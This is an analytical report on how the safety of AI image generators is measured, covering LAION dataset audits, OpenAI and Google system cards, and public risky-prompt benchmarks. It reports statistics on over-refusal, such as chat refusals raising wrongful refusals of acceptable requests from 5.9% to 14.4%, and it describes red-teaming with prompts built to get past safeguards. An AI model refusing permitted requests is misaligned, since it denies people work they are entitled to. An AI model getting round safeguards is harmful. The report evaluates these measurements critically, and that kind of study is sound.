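OpenAI could count words in captions because it owned the data. Outsiders can do similar work on public collections, though they usually can't afford to train a model on the result. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender of nearly 200 million people in a collection of 400 million captioned images. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The researchers then took several thousand words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", and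 calculated how often the pictures matching each word showed women. Next they had Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 draw each word up to 500 times, and made the same calculation for the results.

Differences between words in the collection accounted for about 64% of the differences between words in the generated images, which fits with OpenAI's experience that changing the data changes who appears. This is still a correlation, because Girrbach and colleagues did not train an image generator. The two Stable Diffusion versions also learned from parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, which the researchers assumed to be similar. The text encoder could also bring in the same associations from its own training.

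The best-known audit to force a change examined LAION-5B, a list of about 5.8 billion images on the web with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that it included many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. He found them mainly by comparing digital fingerprints with databases kept by child-protection organisations. According to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material, and reported it to child-protection bodies in the United States and Canada. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) puts the total at more than 3,000 suspected images, about a third of which outside parties had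 confirmed.

LAION, the non-profit group behind the collection, took it offline immediately. As LAION (2023) pointed out, the collection contains links, not pictures, so taking it down did not remove the copies that others had already downloaded. LAION (2024) released a cleaned version in August 2024 after removing 2,236 links that matched the fingerprints. The group calls this number an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. But it covers only images that child-protection organisations already knew about, since fingerprints can't match pictures that no one has listed.

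The audit can't show how much these images affected Stable Diffusion. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, says their presence probably has some influence on a model's output but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can combine concepts it learned separately. Friedrich and colleagues could not legally test this, and excluded such material from their study. Removing the images is justified whatever their effect on the model, because they are illegal and their victims are real people.

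LAION released two cleaned versions with different thresholds for what counted as unsafe, and the stricter one removed nearly three times as many images. This shows how loosely people use the phrase "data filtering". Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, remark that neither policy documents nor academic papers have an agreed definition of it. Some writers mean removing images of the unwanted thing itself, and others mean removing images of one ingredient of it. Many developers also filter for quality, dropping small or poorly captioned pictures, which does nothing to stop a model from drawing any particular subject. The filters in this section differ more than tenfold in how much they removed.

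| Who filtered | What the filter removed | Share of images removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LAION, milder version | Known abuse links, and images with both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords | 1.1% |
| Friedrich and colleagues, one judge | Nine categories of unsafe content | 1.2% |
| LAION, stricter version | The above links, plus most sexual and other adult content | 3.0% |
| OpenAI, DALL·E 2 | Graphic violence and sexual content, plus many harmless images | About 5% |
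| Friedrich and colleagues, four judges | Anything that any of the four judges flagged | About 16% |

A developer who says only that it "filters its training data" could mean any of these. Filtering also doesn't guarantee the intended result. Creţu and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 left out images with high scores for adult content, and that other researchers later showed the model could still produce sexually explicit pictures.

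## Safety figures published by the developers

Developers disclose little about their training images, but some publish results from tests of the finished product. Between March 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI published system cards with safety percentages for GPT-4o's image generator and for ChatGPT Images 2.0, 2.5 and 2.6. These percentages don't show a reliable trend, because OpenAI kept changing the test along with the product.

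### The price of refusing more

OpenAI reported two scores for GPT-4o's image generator, and higher is better for both. "Not unsafe" is the share of test cases in which the system did not produce an image that broke OpenAI's policy. "Not over-refused" is the share in which it did not refuse a request the policy allows.

OpenAI used three sets of test cases. For the first, it asked red teamers (outside testers who try to make a system misbehave) to get past the safeguards by hand, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. For the second, it generated thousands of synthetic conversations from the text of its policies. The third consisted of written prompts meant to reflect real use. OpenAI ran each set twice, once with only the filters on prompts and images, and once with the chat model also able to refuse.

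| Test set | Safeguards | Not unsafe | Not over-refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red teamers' conversations | Filters only | 0.955 | 0.941 |
| Red teamers' conversations | Filters and chat refusals | 0.971 | 0.856 |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters only | 0.969 | 0.899 |
| Synthetic conversations | Filters and chat refusals | 0.975 | 0.830 |
| Real-use prompts | Filters only | 0.929 | 0.996 |
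| Real-use prompts | Filters and chat refusals | 0.932 | 0.993 |

On the red teamers' conversations, chat refusals cut unsafe output from 4.5% to 2.9% and raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. If both scores cover the same 1,000 conversations, the refusals prevented 16 unsafe results and turned away 85 acceptable requests, a ratio of about five to one. On the synthetic conversations, the ratio was more than eleven to one. OpenAI doesn't state whether the over-refusal score covers all the conversations or only the acceptable ones. If it covers only the acceptable ones, fewer requests were wrongly refused than these ratios imply, but chat refusals still reduced unsafe output and increased wrongful refusals.

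Wrongful refusals rose most for violent, abusive and hateful imagery, from 8.3% to 20.5% on 1,266 red-team examples, while unsafe output fell from 8.6% to 4.8%. For erotic content (364 examples), wrongful refusals rose from 8.8% to 11.6% and unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1%. OpenAI's policy generally allows violence in fiction, so the chat model has to distinguish acceptable requests, such as a pirate battle for a school play, from harmful ones, and it often made mistakes.

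The scores for instructions on illicit activities are based on only 25 red-team examples, yet the "not unsafe" score is 0.999. No whole number out of 25 gives 0.999, so OpenAI must have run each example many times or allowed fractional scores, but it doesn't explain which.

The real-use set had the highest rate of unsafe output, at 6.8% even with every safeguard on. OpenAI describes this set as "representative of the actual distribution encountered in production", but also as examples from across its safety categories. The set probably holds sensitive requests of the kind that real users make, because if these were ordinary requests, ordinary users would be getting unsafe images more often than testers who were trying to produce them. The requests may be worded more mildly than a red teamer's, which would explain why the chat model refused almost none of them.

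All these scores measure compliance with OpenAI's own policy, which had just changed. OpenAI tried to block every image of a public figure in its DALL·E models. With GPT-4o, it began to allow images of adult public figures who had not opted out, and became more permissive about borderline violence. A harmless cartoon of a president would have counted as a failure under the old policy and a success under the new one.

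### A filter with both precision and recall

The GPT-4o card is also the only OpenAI card discussed here that gives precision and recall for a single filter, which looks for real children in uploaded photos. On a test set of close to 4,000 images, the filter had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.80 for photorealistic children. It therefore missed about 33 of the 1,113 pictures of children, and about 270 of the roughly 1,350 images it labelled "child" were something else. Recall for photorealistic adults was only 0.776 because the filter labels doubtful cases as children.

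The precision figure depends on the test set, where more than a quarter of the images showed a photorealistic child. The filter wrongly labelled about 9% of the other images "child". If only one upload in ten showed a child and the filter made mistakes at the same rate, it would correctly label 97 of every 1,000 uploads "child" and wrongly label about 84 others, for a precision of just over half. Recall doesn't change with the mix of images, as long as the pictures of children are of the same kind.

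### Who appears in GPT-4o's pictures

OpenAI also tested prompts that don't specify a person's appearance, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". In GPT-4o's pictures of individuals, 79% of the people appeared male and 67% appeared white, compared with 86% and 90% for DALL·E 3. Pictures of groups were closer to gender balance, at 56% male for GPT-4o and 61% for DALL·E 3.

These totals hide how the model treats each prompt. OpenAI made 20 images per prompt, and for 54% of the prompts about individuals every image showed the same gender. It also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of images is:

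H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of each gender. H is 0 if all the images show one gender and 1 if they are evenly split. A model that drew men 79% of the time for every prompt would score 0.74. GPT-4o scored 0.27, apparently averaged over the prompts, so it mostly drew one gender for each description. DALL·E 3 varied gender even less, scoring 0.17.

OpenAI also checked for the opposite mistake, in which a model adds variety that history or the prompt rules out, as with "the founding fathers". GPT-4o's pictures matched expectations 97% of the time and DALL·E 3's 92%. OpenAI says that none of these figures implies a single correct balance.

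### Two percentages for the same 27 images

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, reports a different test. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images in every category it tracks and generated 3,112 images in ordinary mode. An automatic grader, using the consensus of ten judgements, marked 685 of them as violating. OpenAI then checked which of the 685 its filters would have caught, counting the prompt check and the image check separately. It repeated the test in thinking mode, in which the system plans before drawing.

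| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating, according to the grader | 685 (22.0% of all images) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violating images the image check would catch | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Violating images the prompt check would catch | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violating images at least one check would catch | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
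| Violating images both checks would miss | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In ordinary mode the filters missed 27 images. That is 3.9% of the 685 violating images and 0.9% of all 3,112. A reader who sees the two percentages in different places could easily take them for different results, or think that one corrects the other. The 3.9% describes the filters, and the 0.9% describes what happens to someone who submits one of these prompts. The two are linked by a simple formula:

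final unsafe rate = q × (1 − r)

Here q is the unsafe output rate before filtering, and r is the combined recall of the filters. For ordinary mode this gives 0.220 × (1 − 0.961), or about 0.9%. OpenAI's headline figure of 99.1% "safe output" is 100% minus this result.

The 0.9% rate is based on only 27 misses. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 1.3%, so a repeat of the test with similar prompts could easily give 0.7% or 1.1%. The interval accounts only for chance variation, not for mistakes by the grader, which could matter more. The grader passed 2,427 images as acceptable. If it was wrong about 1% of those, there were 24 more violating images, and OpenAI's filters may well have missed most of them, since a company's grader and filters are likely to make the same mistakes. The final rate would then be closer to 1.6%. The grader may also have wrongly flagged some of the 27, which would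 lower the rate.

The breakdown by filter also shows that the system would have let through 87 violating images (2.8% of all images) without the prompt check and 156 (5.0%) without the image check. Each check therefore usually catches the violating images that the other misses.

This card omits over-refusal, which OpenAI had measured a year earlier. OpenAI counted how many of the 685 violating images its filters would stop, but not how many of the other 2,427, so readers can't tell from the card how often the filters block harmless images.

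### Weaker filters, same result

The filters' recall was 87.5% in thinking mode, compared with 96.1% in ordinary mode, but the final unsafe rate was about the same because the model produced far fewer violating images in thinking mode. For thinking mode, the formula gives 0.067 × (1 − 0.875), or about 0.8%. If the filters had kept their ordinary-mode recall, this rate would have been about 0.3%. Ordinary mode's final rate would have been about 2.8% at the lower recall.

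The recall of OpenAI's filters can fall without the filters getting worse. The thinking model's training in softening bad requests probably works best on the blatant ones, which are also the easiest for a filter to catch, and this would leave subtler violating images. The prompt check's recall fell the most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, as expected if the thinking model also toned down the text that the check reads. Recall figures for two models are therefore hard to compare unless the models make the same kind of violating images.

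OpenAI first ran thinking mode on the same 3,112 prompts but got too few violating images to measure recall well, so it ran the prompts again and pooled the results. The total of 6,944 isn't a multiple of 3,112, so some prompts must have produced more images than others. OpenAI doesn't say which, and if it repeated the riskier ones more often, the 6.7% is too high. Repeated images from one prompt also add less information than images from new prompts, so the uncertainty is greater than it would be for 6,944 images from separate prompts.

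### The same product scores 0.9% and 1.64%

In September 2026 OpenAI published a card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst for detail and Flare for speed. It reported that 1.09% of hard prompts led to an unsafe image shown to the user with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare. OpenAI also ran Images 2.0 through the September test, and it scored 1.64%, so both new models did better than the old one. Images 2.0 had scored 0.9% in April, and comparing the new models with that figure would make them look less safe than the old one.

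The 1.64% is above April's interval of 0.6% to 1.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The September card doesn't contain enough detail to identify the cause. OpenAI no longer describes the grader, beyond warning that automated labels may contain errors. It doesn't report the filters' recall or state whether Images 2.0 ran in ordinary or thinking mode. It also changed the filters. The September system analyses uploaded images and prompts together and uses language models for the first check on a request, where the April card mentions classifiers.

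| | GPT-4o, March 2025 | Images 2.0, April 2026 | Images 2.5, September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | Red-team, synthetic and real-use sets | 3,112 hard prompts | Hard prompts, number not stated |
| Judge | Automatic grader | Automatic grader, consensus of ten judgements | Automatic, details not stated |
| Filter recall | Not given | 96.1% ordinary, 87.5% thinking | Not given |
| Over-refusal | 14.4% (red-team set) | Not given | Not given |
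| Unsafe output after all safeguards | 2.9% (red-team set) | 0.9% ordinary, 0.8% thinking | 1.09% Sunburst, 1.41% Flare, 1.64% Images 2.0 |

A reader can infer the number of prompts in the September test from the published percentages. For each policy area, OpenAI gives the shares of safe, blocked and unsafe results for three products, and only certain totals can produce all nine rounded figures. The smallest totals that fit add up to about 3,080 prompts. The overall rates are consistent with 34, 44 and 51 unsafe images out of 3,112, the number of prompts used in April, so OpenAI may well have reused the same prompts. If so, Images 2.0 let through 27 unsafe images in April and 51 in September on the same prompts, and the difference came from the grader, the filters or the way OpenAI ran the product.

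### Sexual content and very small numbers

The September card has the best breakdown by type of content. In the table, the first column of numbers is the inferred total described above, and the other columns are OpenAI's.

| Policy area | Prompts (inferred) | Safe image, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst | Unsafe image shown, Sunburst | Unsafe image shown, Flare | Unsafe image shown, Images 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
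| Sexual content | 193 | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 555 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 467 | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 39 | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 265 | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 282 | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 118 | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
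| Wrongdoing | 245 | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other, such as religious figures | 914 | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

For most kinds of content, the system usually turned a hard prompt into an acceptable picture. For sexual content, only 10.4% of attempts gave a safe image, and the safeguards blocked 89.1%. The low final rate of unsafe images, 0.52%, therefore depends almost entirely on blocking. If the blocks became one percentage point less reliable, the unsafe rate would rise by about 0.9 points for sexual content but only about 0.1 for political images. We can't tell how often the model would have drawn a sexual image without the safeguards, because some blocks happen before it draws anything.

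The unsafe rates for sexual content fall from 2.07% for Images 2.0 to 1.04% for Flare and 0.52% for Sunburst, but these probably correspond to only 4, 2 and 1 images out of 193. The 2.56% rate for extremism is probably one image out of 39.

OpenAI tested the differences with McNemar's test, which suits cases where two models get the same prompts. The test uses only the prompts on which one model failed and the other did not, and measures how often coin tosses would split them at least as unevenly. On sexual content, Images 2.0 failed four times and Sunburst once, so their outcomes differed on at most five prompts. Coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as four to one 37.5% of the time. The test could not have detected any improvement on sexual content, because even if Sunburst had never failed, a four-to-nothing split would happen by chance 12.5% of the time, above the usual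 5% threshold.

OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference in unsafe images shown, in any policy area or overall. This doesn't show that nothing changed. By the inferred counts, Sunburst let through 34 unsafe images, a third fewer than the 51 from Images 2.0, which could be a real improvement that the test was too small to confirm. The significant changes were in the other outcomes. Both new models produced more safe images overall than Images 2.0, and the safeguards blocked fewer attempts. OpenAI didn't adjust for making about 60 comparisons, so a few of its 12 significant results may be due to chance.

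Both new models had their highest unsafe rate on wrongdoing, where they did slightly worse than Images 2.0. OpenAI says the difference isn't significant, which is right, since it amounts to one or two images.

### Images 2.6

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* hub also lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, which the company released on 4 November 2026 with its own Sunburst and Flare versions. According to a news report on the card, Arab48's *تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026), OpenAI used 3,077 hard prompts, and 1.72% of the results with Sunburst and 2.14% with Flare were unsafe images that the safeguards didn't stop. These rates come to about 53 and 66 images.

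The headline rate for OpenAI's newest model has risen from 0.9% to 1.09% to 1.72% across three releases in seven months. Yet Arab48 reports that OpenAI found no significant overall difference between Images 2.6 and 2.5. As in September, the likely explanation is that OpenAI ran Images 2.5 through the new test and got a higher rate than before. Otherwise, the increase from 1.41% to 2.14% on about 3,100 prompts would normally be just large enough to be statistically significant. The test may be getting harder, or the grader stricter, while the product stays about as safe.

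Images 2.6 can also make short GIF animations, which pose a new problem for filters because each frame can be acceptable on its own while the movement or the order of the frames breaks the rules. OpenAI added controls for GIFs, some of them stricter than those for still pictures, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect. Arab48 gives no unsafe rate for GIFs.

### From hard prompts to real users

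OpenAI warns in its 2026 cards that the hard-prompt rates don't show how often real users get forbidden images. The scale is large. In OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), the company puts usage at 4 billion images a week. To estimate the weekly number of unsafe images that come from hard requests, a reader would need one more figure:

unsafe images per week = 4 billion × share of requests as hard as the test prompts × unsafe rate

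If one request in a thousand were as hard as the test prompts, Sunburst's 1.72% would mean about 69,000 unsafe images a week, or about 690 if it were one in 100,000. OpenAI hasn't published the share, so readers can't tell from the cards whether the real number is in the hundreds or the tens of thousands. Ordinary requests that accidentally produce unsafe images would add to the total.

Hard prompts can expose failures that ordinary prompts would miss. In a card for one of its text models, OpenAI explains that its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated", meaning that models did so well on them that progress no longer showed. It therefore built harder tests around cases that its models still handled badly. Ordinary prompts can also reveal too little about image models. If one ordinary request in 100,000 led to an unsafe image, a test of 3,000 ordinary prompts would almost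 always find none. That result would only show that the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, which at OpenAI's scale could still mean millions of unsafe images a week. Hard prompts also supply the violating images needed to measure a filter's recall.

This approach makes a test more useful to engineers comparing two versions than to the public. OpenAI's text cards report tests of the model without the safeguards around it, whereas the final rates in its image cards are for the whole system. A "not unsafe" score for a text model therefore doesn't measure the same thing as one for GPT-4o's image generator.

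OpenAI publishes none of its test prompts with the image cards and doesn't say why. There are sensible reasons to withhold them. A public list would give people prompts that get past the safeguards, and once developers trained their models on it, a good score would no longer mean much. But OpenAI also leaves out figures it could publish without revealing any prompts, including how many prompts it used, how often its grader agrees with people, and how many harmless images its filters block.

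### Pictures that contain instructions

An image can also be dangerous because of the information it contains, as with a diagram that explains how to make a toxin. OpenAI tried to get Images 2.0 to produce such images and had a bioweapons expert review them. In a limited number of cases, the expert found them accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI therefore treated the model as if it had "high capability" in biology, a level in its internal risk framework that calls for stronger safeguards. It also tested its monitor on 772 images in this risk category and reported that precision and recall were comparable to those of its text safeguards, without giving either number.

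OpenAI tested Images 2.5 differently. It took existing biology and cybersecurity questions for language models, told the image model to write its working and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer. Both versions stayed below the "high" threshold in both fields. This doesn't contradict the expert's finding about Images 2.0, since answering exam-style questions inside a picture is a different skill from drawing a clear and accurate diagram on request. OpenAI kept the stronger biology safeguards as a precaution.

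### Google's cards

Google also publishes a card for each of its image models, but the numbers are about quality. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) has nine rows of scores, covering things like overall preference, the accuracy of infographics and the editing of characters. They are Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess, based mostly on people choosing between two pictures. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated d points higher than its rival wins a comparison with probability:

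P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Google's model scored 1073 for overall preference and OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 scored 1047, so people would prefer Google's picture about 54% of the time. For visual quality the gap was 154 points, so they would prefer Google's about 71% of the time. Google gives margins of error for these scores.

The model card gives no equivalent figures for safety. Google describes automated and human evaluations during training, attacks by specialist red teams, tests by evaluators outside the development team and a review before release. It lists the content that its policies forbid, from child sexual abuse material to bad medical advice. It doesn't report how often the model produced such content, before or after filtering, or how often it refused harmless requests. For more on safety it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Flash, the underlying model, but that model's results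 can't replace a test of the images this one produces. The card's known limitations include problems with small text and confusion between left and right, but nothing about unsafe images.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) follows the same pattern, with 16 rows of quality scores and no safety rate. Google says in both cards that it keeps refining its automated safety evaluations to reduce false positives and false negatives, so it must have safety figures that it chose not to include.

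Only OpenAI has published bad numbers, so it looks worse than Google to anyone who searches for them. The two companies' cards can't show which products are safer, because that requires testing both companies' products with the same prompts and the same judge. Outsiders have done this for some products. For example, *A Safety Report*, the companion website to *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026), lists safe rates of 52% for Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) and 40% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 on the public benchmark T2ISafety.

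## Benchmarks of risky prompts

T2ISafety, on which Nano Banana Pro scored 52% and Seedream 4.5 scored 40%, is a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that anyone can run through any model. OpenAI keeps its hard prompts private, so public benchmarks are often the only way to compare models from different developers. But two benchmarks can give very different results for the same model. *T2ISafety* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports an unsafe output rate of 43% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022, while *T2I-RiskyPrompt* reports 79%.

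Both benchmarks use the same method. Their makers list harms, usually from company policies, and collect or write prompts for each one. They generate one or more images per prompt, have a person or a classifier judge them, and average the results. Changing the choice made at any of these steps changes the percentage, and sometimes the ranking of models.

### I2P and HEIM

The first widely used set was I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), released in 2023 with about 4,700 prompts in seven categories, including nudity and violence. It took real users' prompts from Lexica, a searchable gallery of AI images and their prompts. HEIM, a broad evaluation of image models published the same year, used I2P to test for toxic output.

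Many I2P prompts don't ask for anything unsafe. For *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI*, Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts of eight public collections by type of harm. In five of the collections, including I2P, more than 45% of the prompts did not explicitly request a harmful image. I2P therefore measures in large part how often a model produces unsafe images without being asked to.

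Li and colleagues later complained that I2P's prompts had no quality control, and *T2I-RiskyPrompt* describes older sets as having "low effectiveness" because their prompts too often produce harmless pictures. In its tests on eight open models, only 32% of the images from I2P prompts were risky, the lowest figure for any of the six sets compared. That low rate is a weakness for a developer who wants to find failures, but I2P is more useful for learning what happens to users with no bad intentions.

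### T2ISafety

Li and colleagues compiled their list of harms from regulations and the policies of companies such as OpenAI, Midjourney and Google. They divided its three domains (toxicity, privacy and fairness) into 12 tasks and 44 categories. They took prompts from public collections of text that people had typed into image and video generators, then removed near-duplicates and junk such as web addresses. Three language models sorted the remaining prompts into categories, and a label counted only if all three agreed. On a sample, these labels matched human labels about 94% of the time.

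This produced 70,000 prompts, and the test uses 2,669 of them. Each of the six toxicity tasks (sexual content, hate, humiliation, violence, illegal activity and disturbing content) has about 300. Another 646 cover privacy, which includes public figures and trademarks, and 236 test who appears in pictures when the prompt doesn't specify. Li and colleagues chose all the prompts by their text, without first checking whether they led to unsafe pictures.

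The evaluation covered 12 diffusion models and three models that handle text and images in a single network. On toxicity, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) was the safest, with 17.4% of its images unsafe, followed by Playground 2.5 at 35.8%. Most of the others fell between 36% and 50%. PixArt-α was the worst of the diffusion models at 49.9%, and Vila-u, one of the single-network models, had 63.7%. Newer models were not reliably safer or less safe than older ones. Stable Diffusion 3 had the worst privacy score (66.0% unsafe), mainly because it drew public figures when asked.

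However, the ranking rests on inconsistent numbers. For all 12 diffusion models, the six toxicity task scores in the paper's appendix average to a lower unsafe rate than the headline figure. The gap is 2 points for SDXL but 12 for PixArt-α, enough to move PixArt-α from last place to eighth. Li and colleagues also write that PixArt-α is especially prone to sexual and hateful content, but their appendix shows 4.3% unsafe images for sexual prompts, the best result of any model, and 0.5% for hate. A third table, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, matches the headline figure on average, but it lists 45.7% unsafe images for hate where the appendix lists 3.1%. The paper doesn't reconcile these numbers. SDXL ranks first under either version, but the order further down changes.

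Nano Banana Pro, a Google product from late 2025, scored 52%, about the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5's 52.7% for toxicity. Comparing the two scores would be fair only if both teams had used the same subset of prompts, the same judge and the same way of averaging.

### T2I-RiskyPrompt

The Tianjin team wanted prompts that get models to produce harmful images. Its list of harms, drawn from the policies of seven companies and platforms, has six categories (pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright and politics) and 14 subcategories. The team began with 12,251 prompts, taking those on pornography, violence and disturbing content from existing sets, including I2P. For copyright, GPT-4o wrote about 2,000 prompts based on pictures of Disney and Pokémon characters and the logos of 200 large companies. For illegal activities, it listed things that suggest a crime and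 combined them into scenes.

GPT-4o then rewrote the prompts to describe specific scenes in clear, detailed language. It refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so the researchers trained an open language model on the other rewrites and used it for those. After removing prompts that were too similar, they generated two images per prompt with each of two models, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. They checked the images and dropped any prompt that had not produced the intended risky content. This left 6,432 prompts, a little over half of the original set.

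The list of harms is broad enough to include any image of a political leader, even an official portrait, and any picture with blood in it, even a medical illustration. A clear Toyota logo counts as copyright infringement. A model that draws what the user asked for will fail many of these prompts, though some companies would allow the resulting images. OpenAI, for example, now permits images of most adult public figures.

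The team ran eight open models and reported the share of prompts that led to a risky image. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate (92.3%), followed by HiDream (90.3%), FLUX (88.9%), Janus-Pro (88.8%) and CogView4 (88.1%). The three older models had the lowest rates: SDXL (82.0%), Stable Diffusion 1.4 (79.0%) and PixArt-α (77.4%). The researchers conclude that more capable models carry more risk because they follow instructions better. Prompts about illegal trade, which require a scene that hints at a crime, led to a risky image 91.6% of the time with Stable Diffusion 3 and 52.6% with Stable Diffusion 1.4. For logos, which require legible text, the rates were 98.2% and 73.7%.

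Explicit pornography is the main exception. PixArt-α failed on 20.8% of those prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 97.6%. The team noticed that PixArt-α's pictures often didn't match explicit prompts, and suspects that its developers trained it to avoid explicit content. The team saw milder signs of this in SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 but nothing similar for other harms, which suggests that developers have worked mostly on preventing nudity.

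### Prompts kept because they worked

Choosing prompts by testing them on a model makes that model look worse. Suppose models A and B each fail on 500 of 1,000 prompts, so they are equally risky, and 300 of those failures are on the same prompts. If a researcher keeps only the 500 prompts that A failed on, then A fails on 100% of them and B on 60%.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* is open to this bias because the team selected prompts using Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX and then included both models in the ranking. It used the same two random seeds both times, so the test of these models may largely have recreated the images that got the prompts selected. The judge adds to the bias because it checks each prompt's images for the risky elements that the researchers saw during selection, so a model that produces a different kind of harm can pass.

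This can be checked against a separate comparison, in which the team ran all eight models on its own prompts and on five other sets, including I2P and T2ISafety. It generated one image per prompt and used the same automatic judges throughout. The comparison covers only pornography, violence, disturbing content and illegal activities. The table gives the share of risky images, with a simple average for the five other sets.

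| Model | Used to select prompts? | Five other prompt sets | *T2I-RiskyPrompt* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | No | 48.6% | 69.0% |
| PixArt-α | No | 51.4% | 69.9% |
| SDXL | No | 39.1% | 60.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 46.1% | 78.5% |
| FLUX | Yes | 38.9% | 75.8% |
| CogView4 | No | 42.3% | 76.6% |
| HiDream | No | 41.9% | 76.5% |
| Janus-Pro | No | 69.8% | 85.3% |

On each of the five other prompt sets, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced risky images more often than Stable Diffusion 3, which produced them more often than FLUX. On the team's own prompts, Stable Diffusion 3 produced them most often and Stable Diffusion 1.4 least often. The conclusion that more capable models are riskier therefore depends heavily on the prompts.

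However, selection doesn't fully explain the reversal. CogView4 and HiDream played no part in choosing the prompts, yet they also went from safer than Stable Diffusion 1.4 to riskier. Each got worse by about 14 points relative to that model, compared with 12 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 16 for FLUX, the two models involved in the selection.

The rewriting is a likely cause. The older sets contain messy text that real users typed, which newer models may draw as something harmless. GPT-4o's rewrites describe the risky scene explicitly, and newer models are better at drawing what a prompt describes. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so fluent text scores low. The team reports a perplexity of 86 for its prompts, against about 1,900 to 3,100 for the other sets. Selection could also have contributed indirectly, by keeping prompts that any recent model can draw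 and dropping those that worked only on older ones. To separate the two effects, the team would have to run all eight models on the prompts it rejected.

T2ISafety doesn't have this bias. Four models appear in both Li and colleagues' study and the Tianjin team's. Li and colleagues' headline figures rank them, from worst to best, as PixArt-α, Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3 and SDXL. The Tianjin team found the same order when it ran 424 of the T2ISafety prompts with different judges, which supports that ranking. When the team used its own prompts with those same judges, Stable Diffusion 3 moved from third worst to worst. In this case, changing the prompts affected the ranking more than changing the judges did.

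Friedrich and colleagues found that newer open models produce more unsafe images, but this result could depend on the prompts in the same way. Most of their test prompts are adversarial, and a set like I2P might show a flatter trend.

### Several images per prompt

The main ranking in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* uses two images per prompt and counts the prompt as a failure if either is risky. If each image has an independent chance q of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of K images is unsafe is:

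F = 1 − (1 − q)^K

If each image independently has a probability q = 5% of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of three images is unsafe is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. Two papers could therefore report 5% and 14.3% for the same model.

In practice the increase is usually smaller, because unsafe images cluster on certain prompts, as they did in Ziv and Sharif's test. Converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires the results for each prompt.

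The rule can also change which model looks safer. Suppose model A always fails on 30% of the prompts and never on the others, while model B has a 20% chance of failing on each image, whatever the prompt. A has the higher failure rate per image, 30% against 20%. But if each prompt gets three images and counts as failed when any of them is unsafe, A still scores 30% and B scores 48.8%. Both counts are correct. A's failures would be easier to block because they come from particular prompts, while anyone who tries one of these prompts a few times on B has a good chance of getting an unsafe image.

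The Tianjin team's selection stage, which produced 20,792 risky images from 6,432 prompts, gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. If all of these were among the four images the team made per prompt, 81% of the images were risky. In the ranking, Stable Diffusion 3 failed 92.3% of prompts and FLUX failed 88.9%. People judged the images in the selection stage and a classifier judged those in the ranking, so the gap isn't due only to counting images instead of prompts.

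### The mix of harms

A benchmark's overall score is a weighted average:

overall rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here r is the unsafe rate for one type of harm and w is that harm's share of the total weight. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* gives each of its 14 subcategories equal weight, however many prompts it has. The four kinds of illegal activity therefore make up 29% of the score and pornography makes up 14%, although most of the illegal activity subcategories have fewer than 300 prompts.

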